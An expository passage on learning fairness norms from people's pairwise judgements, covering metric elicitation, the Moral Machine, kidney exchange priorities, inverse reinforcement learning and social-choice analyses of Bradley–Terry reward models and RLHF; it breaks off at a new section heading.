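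These results show that the search finds the rater's formula if she has one, but a real rater may not. If she accepts any gap of up to 5 percentage points and rejects anything larger, no value of λ describes her. The formula also treats a gap as equally bad in both directions, so it cannot represent someone who minds it more when the poorer group is refused more often. And a rater who finds the refusal of a whole group outrageous may be unwilling to weigh it against anything, although the method depends on her making such comparisons.

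Hiranandani and colleagues say that a panel of experts or a population of users could replace the rater. But the majority of a panel may prefer program 1 to program 2, program 2 to program 3, and program 3 to program 1, and no formula can reproduce those preferences. They also suggest running two programs on a website and counting the one that keeps users more engaged as preferred, but engagement is a poor measure of fairness. *Quadratic Metric Elicitation for Fairness and Beyond* (2020) allows more complicated formulas, in which large gaps can count more than proportionally. It treats the idea that comparisons can put numbers on a person's preferences as a hypothesis that still needs testing.

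### Ten people weigh missed cancers

*Classification Performance Metric Elicitation and Its Applications* (Hiranandani, 2021) later reported a small test with ten people aged 25 to 28, all with some graduate education. They compared computer systems that labelled patients as at high or low risk of cancer. The test did not compare groups of patients, so the software had only one trade-off to find, which took at most 15 questions. It then asked each person 15 more questions to check the result.

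Everybody thought missing a cancer was worse than raising a false alarm, but nobody was fully sure how much worse. Based on the fitted weights, a missed cancer was between about 2 and about 31 times as bad as a false alarm, depending on the person. The highest figure is very rough because the search stopped once it had narrowed the range to 0.05. Still, the disagreement is large for ten people of similar age and education.

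The fitted weights predicted between 73% and 100% of each person's answers to the check questions. *Metric Elicitation; Moving from Theory to Practice* (2022), which describes the same study, emphasises that the figure was above 85% for nine of the ten participants. Hiranandani acknowledges that there was no baseline for comparison. Most participants said they preferred the system that missed fewer cancers, so a program that always chose that system might also have predicted many of their answers.

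### The Moral Machine

Far more people have answered questions on the Moral Machine, a website about self-driving cars whose brakes have failed. Visitors choose between two outcomes, such as killing three passengers or killing a pedestrian who is crossing on a red light. Somebody dies in either case, so the scarce good is safety. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues reported in *The Moral Machine Experiment* (2018) that the site had collected 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. They grouped countries by their visitors' average choices and found three broad clusters, which they called Western, Eastern and Southern. The preference for sparing the young over the old was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern cluster.

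*Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) uses the same data to model each of 137 countries as a single voter. It fits a Bradley–Terry model that gives each country 24 weights on features of the dilemmas. It leaves out countries with too few answers and countries whose model correctly predicted less than half of the answers it was fitted to. Small countries have as much say as large ones. Each country is also represented by a single set of preferences, though Henrich and colleagues' ultimatum games found far more variation within societies than between them.

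Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, gave every person a vote instead. They used 18,254,285 comparisons from 1,303,778 people to build a system that could choose for the car, once every technical way of avoiding the accident and every legal rule had failed to settle the matter. For each person, the software learns a list of weights, β, on features such as the number of victims and their ages. If x lists the features of an outcome, the chance that this person prefers outcome A to outcome B is:

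$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\big(\beta \cdot (x_A - x_B)\big)$$

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, whose curve looks much like the Bradley–Terry model's. A car has no time to run a million models during an accident, so the software averages everybody's weights in advance. The car then uses the average weights to score each possible outcome and picks the one with the highest score.

Noothigattu and colleagues proved that most familiar voting rules would pick the same outcome from a summary of this kind, so the choice among those rules doesn't matter. But averaging people's preferences to produce the summary already determines how disagreement is treated. The model gives more weight to people who answer very consistently, so four people who almost always choose one outcome can outweigh six who choose the other 84% of the time. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (2023) raises the opposite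 worry, that a minority will win too few of the disputed cases, especially if people misstate their preferences to gain influence.

The individual models are also unreliable. Noothigattu and colleagues recommend a few dozen comparisons per person, but the Moral Machine's visitors averaged 14, which is very little evidence for learning how someone weighs age, health, numbers and species all at once.

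WeBuildAI, a 2019 project by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, applied voting to food donations. Its participants were involved in the donations, whereas visitors to the Moral Machine have no particular connection with the accidents they judge. Donors, volunteers, recipient organisations and staff each helped to build a model of their own judgement, and the project combined the models' votes on where a donation should go. *The Right to AI* (2025) cites the project as evidence that people trust such tools more when they understand how and why the tools use certain data. It also warns that people tire of being consulted if their input changes nothing.

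### Who should get the kidney?

Some patients who need a kidney have a relative or friend who is willing to donate one but has an incompatible blood type. In a kidney exchange, such pairs swap donors. Suppose one patient has blood type A and a donor of type B, while two others have type B and donors of type A. The first pair can swap with either of the others but not with both, so one of the type B patients must go without. Both swaps result in two transplants, so an algorithm that only maximises the number of transplants has no basis for choosing between them.

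Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues (2020), in *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, used people's judgements to break such ties. They first asked 100 online workers which facts about patients a policy should consider and which it should ignore. Age came first, with 80 mentions for considering it and 10 for ignoring it, though the instructions had given age as an example. Health related to patients' own behaviour came next, followed by other aspects of health. Only 18 people suggested considering whether the patient had dependants, and the researchers left this out.

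They then described eight imaginary patients, who were 30 or 70 years old, had drunk one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and had skin cancer in remission or no other major illness. Another 289 workers judged all 28 pairs. The healthy 30-year-old who rarely drank won 94% of comparisons, and an otherwise identical patient with cancer in remission won 77%. Age mattered a great deal, but a healthy 70-year-old who rarely drank still won 56%, ahead of a 30-year-old heavy drinker with cancer in remission, who won 44%.

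Freedman and colleagues used these answers to give each type of patient a weight, w. The chance that a rater chooses patient i over patient j is then w_i/(w_i + w_j), which is the Bradley–Terry model with w = e^score. If several matchings allow the same maximum number of transplants, the algorithm picks the one whose patients have the highest total weight. It never gives up a transplant to favour a high-priority patient, which is a substantial moral decision that the researchers made without asking the raters.

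Noothigattu and colleagues object that these weights measure how often people choose a patient, not how much good the transplant does. If people choose a young patient over an old one 90% of the time, the young patient's weight is nine times as large, but treating her may not benefit society nine times as much.

The objection matters when matchings differ in more than one patient. Suppose one matching treats patients with weights of 9 and 1, and another treats two patients with weights of 4. Adding the weights favours the first matching, by 10 to 8. Adding the Bradley–Terry scores, which are the logarithms of the weights, favours the second, by 2.8 to 2.2. Both calculations fit the raters' answers equally well, because nobody asked the raters to compare one pair of patients with another. To decide between the calculations, one would have to ask them whether it is better to treat the two middling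 cases or the strongest and the weakest.

In Freedman and colleagues' simulations, however, the exact weights made little difference as long as the order of the patients stayed the same. Using priorities at all made a significant difference, but mainly to pairs whose combination of blood types is hard to match. Patients in these pairs compete for a few suitable partners, so whether they are matched often depends on the tie-break. The researchers present the study as a proof of concept and say that a real exchange would have to involve doctors, policymakers and patients in setting the weights.

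A follow-up, *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020), learns how weights vary between people rather than assuming that one set can represent everyone. It draws a new set at random as the algorithm makes its matches. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) examines how people reach their decisions. Interviewers asked participants which facts about patients mattered to them, then had them talk through three hard choices. A script generated one of these choices from facts the participant had just named. People cared about different facts and combined them in different ways, and some used shortcuts. A weighted sum can predict the choices of someone who uses a shortcut, but it may misdescribe their reasons and mispredict their choices when the shortcut and the sum give different answers.

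### Seventy-five people rate a kidney predictor

Surgeons turn down many kidneys from deceased donors, and an existing program predicts how likely they are to accept a given kidney for a given patient. In *Learning Social Fairness Preferences from Non-Expert Stakeholder Opinions in Kidney Placement*, Telukunta, Rao and colleagues (2024) asked the public how fair this program is. They recruited 85 people online and kept the answers of 75. Participants saw ten donors, each with ten possible recipients, along with the program's predictions and the surgeons' decisions. They rated the program's fairness from 1 to 7, rather than comparing it with another program, first overall and then between older and younger patients, women and men, and black patients and others.

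The researchers assumed that people judge a program by a weighted mix of six measures of group fairness, and estimated the weights that best explained the ratings. *Accuracy equality*, which requires predictions to be right equally often for both groups, had the largest weight, between 38% and 48%. *Predictive equality*, which requires equal rates of wrongly predicted acceptance, had the second largest for age and sex. *Equal opportunity*, which compares how often the program predicted acceptance for patients who did get the kidney, had almost no weight. Telukunta and colleagues conclude that the public cares about accuracy equality and predictive equality, and considers the program reasonably fair.

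There are several reasons to doubt the first conclusion. The program looked fair by accuracy equality and unfair by equal opportunity. If participants just rated the program favorably, the software would tend to infer that they valued the measures on which the program scored well, whatever their actual reasons. This cannot be the whole explanation, because the program also scored well on calibration, which received little weight.

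The cases were also too small to reveal a concern for equal opportunity. A deceased donor can supply at most two kidneys, so only one or two of the ten patients received one. Comparing recipients across groups therefore meant comparing one person with another, or was impossible. In the paper's example table, the program gave nine of the ten patients at least a 50% chance of acceptance, but only one received a transplant. Participants who saw such tables may have been judging whether the predictions made sense at all.

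Two of the six measures also cancel out if the software gives them the same weight. Equal opportunity uses the share of transplanted patients for whom the program predicted acceptance, while the sixth measure, as the paper defines it, uses the share for whom it predicted refusal. The two shares add up to 100%, so any gap between groups has the same size on both measures but the opposite sign.

The learning algorithm is also sensitive to its starting weights. In simulations, it converged well from random weights but not from equal weights on all six measures, and the paper does not explain why. The survey analysis began from random weights, so it avoided this failure, but a method for discovering people's standards should reach much the same answer from any reasonable starting point. Adding more simulated participants or cases hardly improved the results.

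### Inferring fairness from past decisions

Sometimes nobody needs to answer questions, because an institution has already made thousands of decisions. Blandin and Kash (2024), in *Learning Fairness from Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, imagine a university admissions board with a reputation for fairness. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with behaviour, such as the board's decisions, and looks for a reward that would explain it. In its simplest form, their reward is:

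$$R = w_1 \times \text{accuracy} \;-\; w_2 \times \text{gap in acceptance rates} \;-\; w_3 \times \text{gap among the qualified}$$

The software scores the board's decisions on each of these terms, along with those of a classifier that decides at random. It finds the weights that best separate the two sets of scores, then trains a new classifier to do as well as possible under those weights. It repeats this, each time separating the board from all the earlier classifiers, until the newest one scores about the same as the board. In the experiments, the results settled within 15 rounds.

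The "experts" were four existing fairness algorithms rather than an admissions board. They classified people from census data as having high or low incomes. When an algorithm was designed to equalise acceptance rates, the software gave the gap in acceptance rates a high weight. It also identified an algorithm designed to treat qualified people equally. For another, which keeps each group's prediction errors within a limit, the weights showed no clear pattern.

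The board's reputation may be undeserved. If the board has favoured applicants from certain schools for decades, the software will infer that it gives little weight to the resulting gap, and will train a classifier that does the same. Blandin and Kash acknowledge that their method may learn an expert's bias. Asking raters does not remove prejudice either, but it at least lets them say that past practice was wrong. Records of decisions show only what an institution did (a descriptive norm), but the software treats them as showing what ought to be done (an injunctive norm).

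Blandin and Kash also note that different rewards can explain the same decisions equally well. Suppose 40% of applicants in each of two groups are qualified, and a board admits exactly those. The board may want accuracy, equal acceptance rates, or equal treatment of the qualified, since its decisions satisfy all three. The difference matters if what the software has learned is then applied in a region where 60% of one group and 20% of the other are qualified. A board that wanted accuracy would admit 60% and 20%, while one that wanted equal acceptance rates might admit 40% of each.

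### Taking a rule somewhere else

Blandin and Kash tested whether weights learned from decisions about people in Massachusetts could be used to train classifiers for Mississippi, where incomes are much lower. On most measures of fairness, these classifiers came closer to what the expert algorithms would have done in Mississippi than classifiers that copied the Massachusetts decisions did. The weights describe an aim that new classifiers can be trained to meet with new data, whereas copying reproduces decisions that suited the old population.

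The researchers then reused the weights from the income prediction task to predict whether house prices in districts around Boston were above the median. The two groups were districts with more and fewer black residents. The classifiers again behaved much like the expert algorithms, especially those with a simple fairness goal. But neither task involved giving anything to anyone, and each expert algorithm applied the same fixed formula in both. The experiment shows that software can recover such a formula and carry it over, but leaves open whether people would want the same formula in both settings.

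People's own trade-offs do change with the setting. In Krupka and Weber's dictator games, the amount of money it took to get people to break the norm fell by about half when the stake was halved. A rule that stated this amount as a share of the stake would have done fairly well in the smaller game, where a fixed dollar amount would have failed. Changing the units would not have helped with the Orma, for whom wealth mattered only in the game that resembled a harambee.

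Hiranandani and colleagues say that a learned formula can be reused on a new dataset or application as long as the expert believes that the context and the trade-offs are the same. This condition is sensible, but it requires asking the expert again. Another possibility is to collect judgements from many places at the outset. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) describes a model for allocating humanitarian aid that would learn from people in many cultures, though so far it has learned only from simulated answers.

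The comparisons do not record the reasons behind a rule, which an expert would need to know to decide whether it still applied. Freedman and colleagues' raters gave lower priority to heavy drinkers. They may have thought that these patients had helped cause their own illness, or that a transplant would do them less good. If a patient's kidneys had failed because of an inherited disease, her drinking would be irrelevant under the first reason but could still count against her under the second.

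## What happens when people with different norms are pooled

Developers usually put all raters' answers into one dataset and fit a single reward model to it. If the raters hold different norms, this amounts to holding a vote, though nobody has chosen the voting rule. Bradley–Terry learning applies an old voting rule that can favour one option over another even when most raters prefer the second.

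### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's answer but does not reach the reward model. Each rater's identity is hidden context when developers pool answers anonymously. Other examples are facts that only the rater knows, such as whether the ten dollars were wages or a windfall, instructions that differ between raters, passing moods, and slips of attention. The reward model gives each option only one score, so fitting it must somehow average over all of these.

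The averaging is sometimes harmless. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that if hidden context adds the same kind of random noise to every option independently, the fitted scores usually rank the options by their average value to the raters. Slips of attention may be roughly this kind of noise, but differences in norms are not, because they raise the value of particular options for some people and lower it for others.

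### An option that nobody ranks first

Suppose a village must divide the harvest from a shared field. It could give everyone an equal share, give shares in proportion to work, or give more to those in greater need. Sixty per cent of raters rank equal shares first, proportional shares second and need-based shares last. The other 40% rank proportional shares first, need-based shares second and equal shares last.

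If researchers show raters only the equal and proportional rules, the equal rule wins by 60 to 40 and gets the higher score. If they add the need-based rule and show every pair equally often, the raters answer as follows.

| Rule | Chosen over equal | Chosen over proportional | Chosen over need-based | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | (50%) | 60% | 60% | 0.567 |
| Proportional | 40% | (50%) | 100% | 0.633 |
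| Need-based | 40% | 0% | (50%) | 0.300 |

The last column is the *Borda count*, the average share of raters who prefer an option to each of the options, counting a comparison with itself as a half. Including the need-based rule makes proportional shares the winner, although nobody's preferences have changed and nobody ranks the need-based rule first. Everyone prefers proportional shares to need-based ones, while only 60% prefer equal shares to need-based ones.

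Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that a Bradley–Terry reward model ranks options by their Borda counts if it is trained on unlimited answers, all pairs appear equally often, and it can give each option any score. In the village, with the equal rule's score set to 0, the best-fitting scores are 0.31 for the proportional rule and −1.24 for the need-based rule. The reward model therefore predicts that raters will choose the proportional rule over the equal rule 58% of the time, when only 40% do. A policy trained on these scores would pay people by their work.

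To see why the theorem holds, consider the point at which the scores fit the answers as well as possible. Raising or lowering one option's score slightly can no longer reduce the total penalty. In the Bradley–Terry model, this happens only when the option's predicted average win rate equals its actual one:

$$\text{Borda}(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{c} \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r(a)-r(c))}}$$

Here n is the number of options. The fitted scores predict that proportional beats equal 58% of the time and beats need-based 82% of the time. The true figures are 40% and 100%, so both predictions are wrong, but each pair adds up to 140%. The right-hand side of the equation rises with r(a), and every option faces the same set of opponents, so an option with a higher Borda count must have a higher score. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the equation back to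 a 1929 paper on scoring tournaments by the mathematician Ernst Zermelo.

### The designers' influence on the vote

Halpern and colleagues also give a version of the theorem for options that appear unequally often. An option's Borda count is then its average win rate against the options that raters see. In the village, proportional shares win only if the need-based rule makes up more than a fifth of the options shown. If it makes up a tenth, equal shares win by 0.555 to 0.505. The people who choose how often each option appears can therefore determine which norm wins.

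This can also happen by accident. If software generates dozens of slightly different need-based plans and only one or two of the others, the proportional rule benefits. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to options with many near-duplicates, but somebody must define how close two options have to be to count as near-duplicates. A programmer may see a 55–45 split as nearly the same as an equal one, while a rater who insists on equality may see it as a different principle.

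Many language model developers also replace the answers on each pair with the majority's answer before fitting the reward model. Halpern and colleagues point out that this changes the voting rule to *Copeland's*, which ranks options by how many majority contests they win. In the village, equal shares win two contests, proportional shares one and need-based shares none. Equal shares therefore become the winner again, because of a step that looks like removing noise from the data.

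### A minority that cares more

Borda counts depend on how many people prefer an option and ignore how strongly they prefer it. Suppose eight of ten households are comfortable and two are hungry. An equal division of food is worth 3 points to each comfortable household and 1 to each hungry one, while a need-based division is worth 2 and 9. The need-based division has the higher average, 3.4 against 2.6. But if each household chooses the division worth more to it, 80% choose the equal one, and its Bradley–Terry score is higher by 1.4.

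If the need-based division had been worth only 2 points to the hungry, equal division would have had the higher average. But the households would have given the same answers, so no method could use the comparisons to distinguish the two cases.

Wavering answers contain a little information about how strongly people prefer an option. If each household follows its own Bradley–Terry model, raising the hungry households' preference from 1 point to 8 lowers the overall vote for equal division only from 64% to 58%. Once someone is almost certain to choose an option, caring about it more does not change the data further.

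Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users are well off and prefer not to read about Pell Grants, an American aid programme for low-income students. Training on their answers makes the chatbot mention the grants less, which slightly helps the majority but badly hurts the students who need the money. The researchers also warn that letting the people with the most extreme preferences decide could be dangerous.

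Average welfare is also only one standard of fairness. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, one option is worth 2 points to everyone, and another is worth 3 points to half of the people and 1 point to the rest. The averages are equal, but the first option scores higher under a rule that multiplies people's welfare instead of adding it. A rater who believes in equal shares may agree that the hungry would benefit more from an unequal division but still think that division unfair.

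### How much welfare pooling can lose

In economics and computer science, a method's *distortion* is the worst-case ratio of the best possible average welfare to the average welfare the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, the method achieves half the best possible average welfare. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) calculates distortion for pooled preference learning. It assumes that each option is worth between 0 and 1 to each person, and that each person's answers follow their own Bradley–Terry model, where β measures how reliably people answer. At β = 5, someone who values one option at 1 and another at 0 chooses the first 99.3% of the time.

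Some loss is unavoidable. Suppose that a town can spend a gift on one of many projects. A fifth of the residents value a wheelchair ramp at 1 and every other project at 0. The rest value the ramp at 0 and every other project at 0.1. At β = 5, about half of all answers favour the ramp over any other project, because the residents who value it almost always choose it and the rest often choose it too. Comparisons between the other projects also split evenly, yet the ramp is worth 0.2 on average and the others 0.08. If each resident answers only one question, no method can identify the ramp as the most valuable project.

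Gölz and colleagues used an example of this kind to prove that, with one answer per person and many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

$$\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}$$

At β = 5, this limit is about 2.5. *Nash learning* achieves it. The method looks for an option, or a random mixture of options, that raters on average prefer to any alternative or like equally well, and it does not fit scores. In the village, it would choose equal shares. Alipour and Goyal (2026) proved in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* that the Borda rule's distortion is at most twice this limit, or about 5.1 at β = 5. Copeland's rule has the same upper bound.

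These guarantees depend on people sometimes giving different answers to the same comparison. *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice* (2025) notes that without any assumptions about people's utilities, no rule that always picks a single winner has bounded distortion. The formula above also grows without limit as β rises. Raters with firm norms give the same answer every time, so the guarantees are weakest for them.

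The loss can be worse when developers limit how far training may move a language model from its starting point, as they usually do. Gölz and colleagues show that the distortion of standard training can then grow exponentially with β. In their example, raters mostly compare options a and b with a popular third option, c, so the scores of a and b reflect how each does against c. If the limit lets the model produce c only rarely, training has to choose between a and b, and it may choose the one with far lower average welfare. Nash learning keeps its guarantee under such a limit. All of these figures describe worst cases and don't measure how much welfare is lost with real raters.

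### When raters gain by lying

In the village, supporters of equal shares are a majority but lose. They could win by lying about just one pair, claiming to prefer need-based shares to proportional ones when everyone in the village actually prefers proportional shares. If all of them lied, the proportional rule's Borda count would fall from 0.633 to 0.433, below the 0.567 of equal shares. Equal shares would still win if just over a third of them lied.

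*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) examines two methods designed for raters with diverse preferences and proves that both reward raters who lie about their preferences. With one of the methods, a single dishonest rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. In the paper's example, a rater exaggerates her preference about a feature that matters to no one, including her, and this shifts the choice on features that do matter.

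A method is *strategyproof* if no rater can gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that any strategyproof method with k raters may achieve as little as 1/k of the best possible welfare, or one-tenth with ten raters. The proof uses the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a classic result about voting, which implies that such a method must either always follow one particular rater or always choose between the same two options.

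One proposed compromise is to fit a separate reward model to each rater and take the median of the raters' weights on each feature. Suppose five raters' weights on need are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 9. If the last rater claims 900 instead, the average rises from 3.8 to 182, but the median stays at 3. Raters can still gain something by lying, but under further assumptions about which outcomes are possible, that gain shrinks as each rater answers more questions.

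These proofs do not show how often raters lie in this way, which would have to be measured. Contractors who judge clips of a robot have little reason to lie, because they will never meet it. The villagers have more reason, because they have to live with the rule. But living with the rule also makes them better judges of it, so excluding everyone with an interest would be a poor solution.

### Estimating a spread of scores

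Siththaranjan and colleagues propose *distributional preference learning* as a way to notice hidden context. Instead of a single score, the reward model gives each option a range of possible scores. In one version, this is a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the chance that a rater prefers A to B is:

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

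As in the Moral Machine model, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. A wide curve indicates that something outside the model's input strongly affects how people judge the option. More data will not make the curve narrow if people really differ.

The researchers summarise the effect of hidden context in a dataset with r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the options. They tested it on comparisons between chatbot replies. Raters were told to prefer the more helpful and honest reply in half of the comparisons, and the more harmless one in the other half. The bell-curve model gave an r² of 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two together. The conflict between the two standards was therefore detectable from the fall in r², even though the model had no information about which instructions a rater had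 received.

A second version of the method, which divides each option's score among a fixed set of values, gave r² values of 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Its r² for the harmlessness data alone was therefore the same as the first version's r² for the mixture. No particular value of r² proves that raters hold different norms, since ordinary noise also lowers it. The researchers could interpret the drop in r² because they already knew how to separate the two halves of the data.

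Developers can also use wide curves to choose which options to examine by hand and to train models more cautiously. Some prompts trick chatbots into harmful replies that are also helpful to the person asking. With ordinary learning on the mixed data, the reward model scored the harmful reply above a safe one for 25% of such prompts. The second version, which gives each reply a range of scores, did so for 32% when the researchers compared average scores, but for only 13% when they compared scores near the bottom of each range. With the lower scores, it still judged helpfulness as accurately as before.

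Applied to fairness, the same caution would favour options that few people strongly dislike, which is itself a choice about whose objections count. The method also has trouble with opposed camps because it draws the scores of two options independently. It cannot represent that the villagers who rate equal shares highest also rate need-based shares lowest.

### A reward model that overrules everyone

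Another way to judge a voting rule is to list conditions, called *axioms*, that any acceptable rule should meet. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, applied this approach to reward learning, using two main axioms:

- **Pareto optimality:** if every rater prefers A to B, A must rank above B.
- **Pairwise majority consistency:** if there is a ranking that agrees with the majority on every pair, and the reward model can express it, the result must be that ranking.

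In the village example, Bradley–Terry learning violates the second condition. Majorities prefer equal to proportional, proportional to need-based, and equal to need-based, but it puts proportional first. It does respect unanimous preferences in this example, because an option that everyone prefers to another always has a higher Borda count.

That protection disappears when the reward model cannot score each option freely. In practice it has to score options nobody has judged, so it calculates each score from the option's features. Ge and colleagues studied the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of the features, and proved that Bradley–Terry learning can then break both axioms.

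In a small example built on the same idea, a cooperative spends part of its profits on bonuses for hard workers and on aid for members in need. Three-quarters of the raters value a coin of aid three times as much as a coin of bonuses. The other quarter want only low bonuses.

| Plan | Bonuses | Aid | Fitted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300 | 100 | 1.93 |
| 2 | 200 | 100 | 1.39 |
| 3 | 100 | 0 | 0.542 |
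| 4 | 98 | 1 | 0.534 |

Everybody prefers plan 4 to plan 3. The larger group thinks the extra coin of aid outweighs the two lost coins of bonuses, and the smaller group prefers lower bonuses. Yet the best-fitting reward model scores plan 3 higher, because it gives 100 coins of bonuses a weight of 0.54 and 100 coins of aid only 0.31.

The raters split three to one on all the other pairs, and the weights that best predict those answers favour bonuses. Plan 4 would rank above plan 3 only if aid had more than twice the weight of bonuses, which would make the other predictions worse. Plans 3 and 4 are so alike that ranking them in the wrong order adds very little to the prediction error.

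Unanimity can still fail with a more flexible reward model. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) proved this for polynomials of any fixed degree and for small neural networks in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*. Better data can help. A weighted sum does respect unanimity in an idealised setting where the compared options differ equally often in every direction and always by the same amount, though it may still go against majorities. For the cooperative, this would mean showing more pairs that differ mainly in aid.

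Hollender and Kraiczy acknowledge that large groups of raters rarely agree perfectly. They consider the axiom more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and honesty. Halpern and colleagues defend the axiom as a minimum requirement, since every standard voting rule satisfies it when the rule can rank options freely.

### Ge and colleagues' alternative

Ge and colleagues first tried fitting the reward model to majority verdicts instead of individual answers. This satisfies majority consistency but can still violate unanimity. They proved that every rule can violate unanimity if it produces a weighted sum and depends only on which option the majority prefers in each pair.

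Their solution, called *leximax Copeland subject to Pareto optimality*, first rules out every ranking that contradicts a unanimous preference. It then gives first place to the option that wins the most majority contests, provided that some weighted sum can put it there, and fills each later place in the same way. For the cooperative it would produce the order 1, 2, 4, 3, which is also the larger group's own ranking.

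The rule meets both axioms and two others: an option that most raters rank first must win, and a winner must not lose because a rater moves it up. But Ge and colleagues assume that a weighted sum can express each rater's ranking. Their results are theoretical, and they don't claim that the rule trains better systems.

Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, drop the assumption about raters' rankings. They add a separate correction to each option's score and look for the smallest total correction that satisfies the axioms. A new option has no correction, so they also adjust the weights to violate fewer unanimous and majority preferences. On real data that recorded each person's answers separately, their weights violated about 16% fewer of these preferences than weights from ordinary Bradley–Terry learning.

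### The case for pooling

The village must divide a single harvest, and a hospital with one kidney must choose a single recipient. Separate reward models for groups with different norms would not settle either decision. Some rule has to combine the norms, even if it only determines whose norm applies.

The Borda winner is also easy to defend. In the village, 40% of people rank equal shares last, while nobody ranks proportional shares last. Someone who wants a rule everyone can accept might prefer proportional shares, even though they would lose a direct vote against equal shares. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda's tendency to favour broadly acceptable options, and the usual complaint that it rewards bland ones.

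Every other rule has faults too. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no rule for combining people's rankings into one can meet three modest conditions at once: respecting unanimous preferences, ranking any two options using only people's views about those two, and letting no single person dictate the result. The Borda rule fails the second condition, which is why need-based shares could change the winner.

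Majority voting meets that demand but can produce a cycle, as with the panel comparing loan programs. Suppose a third of the villagers rank the rules equal, proportional, need-based; another third, proportional, need-based, equal; and the rest, need-based, equal, proportional. Each rule then loses to one of the others by two to one. Nash learning would choose among the three at random. A village might accept a lottery for a single harvest, but a norm that changed at random every year would give people little to rely on. Ge and colleagues' rule has a different flaw, which is that two groups may separately arrive at the same ranking but get another one when they vote together.

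The Borda rule compares well with simpler methods on average welfare. Alipour and Goyal found that its worst-case loss does not depend on the number of options. If a system instead followed a randomly chosen rater's favourite, the loss could grow in proportion to that number, because many people's favourites may be bad for everyone else.

Designers can still base a shared rule on better information than anonymous answers. With one comparison per person, a population of people with slight preferences can look the same as one split into firm camps. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per person can be enough to work out how many people hold each kind of preference, if those preferences have a fairly simple structure. Designers must record which answers came from the same person to use this method, but they could then choose openly whether to maximise average welfare, protect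 the worst-off or apply some other standard.

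## Learning a separate value system for each group

If designers know which answers came from the same person, they can learn several sets of priorities and train a policy for each, instead of merging everybody's norms into one reward model. A *value system* is the relative weight a person or group gives to different values, such as equality and reward for work. A *grounding* defines what each value means in a given task by ranking behaviours on that value alone.

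### MORAL: two demonstrators and one judge

An early method combined people who show a machine what to do with someone who compares the results. Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022), in *MORAL*, used inverse reinforcement learning to work out a separate reward function from each demonstrator's behaviour. A judge then compares pairs of trajectories, and her answers determine how much weight each function gets. If r₁ and r₂ are a trajectory's totals under two demonstrators' functions, its score is:

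$$R(\tau) = w_1 r_1(\tau) + w_2 r_2(\tau)$$

The Bradley–Terry model converts differences in this score into the chance of each answer, and the software tracks how plausible each pair of weights is. Suppose one demonstrator helps people and the other cleans floors, and the judge's weights are either 0.8 for helping and 0.2 for cleaning, or the reverse. Trajectory A scores 2 points higher than trajectory B on helping and 2 points lower on cleaning. A judge who favours helping picks A 77% of the time, and one who favours cleaning picks it 23% of the time. If the two sets of weights seemed equally likely beforehand and the judge picks A, the chance that she favours helping rises to 77%. The software looks for pairs of trajectories where either answer would rule out many possible weights.

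Peschl and colleagues tested the method in two simple grid worlds. In one, Emergency, a simulated robot shares a six-by-six grid with six lost people and a fire extinguisher. Its built-in goal rewards time spent at the extinguisher, and 50 demonstrations show how to rescue people. After 25 comparisons, the robot rescued 5.76 people on average and still spent about 40 of its 75 steps at the extinguisher. A robot trained with Christiano and colleagues' method on 1,000 comparisons rescued nearly as many people but spent only about 12 steps at the extinguisher. That method had a harder task, though, because it received neither the demonstrations nor the built-in goal.

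In Delivery, the robot has 50 steps on a larger grid to deliver packages, help people and clean tiles, and it breaks any vase it steps on. One demonstrator helped people and the other cleaned, and both avoided the vases. The researchers asked for various mixes of the three tasks, such as three times as much delivering as helping or cleaning. With 25 comparisons for each mix, most trained policies came close to the requested mix.

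Both experiments used trained programs to produce the demonstrations and a fixed rule to decide the comparisons, with no human participants. In Emergency, the rule selected whichever trajectory rescued more people and used time at the extinguisher to break ties. Replacing a tenth of the rule's choices with random ones made the results in Delivery markedly worse, and human judges would probably be inconsistent too.

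In another test, the judge always preferred the trajectory that broke more vases, yet the robot broke fewer and fewer. Both demonstrators had avoided vases and the weights could not be negative, so no combination of the two reward functions favoured breaking vases. Peschl and colleagues see this as protection against malicious judges, but it would also preserve a prejudice that all the demonstrators shared. If every demonstrator served people from their own neighbourhood first, a judge who objected could not train the robot to do otherwise.

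MORAL also needs a single person to decide how much each of the demonstrators' norms counts, after the software has learned those norms separately.

### Sorting people by their answers

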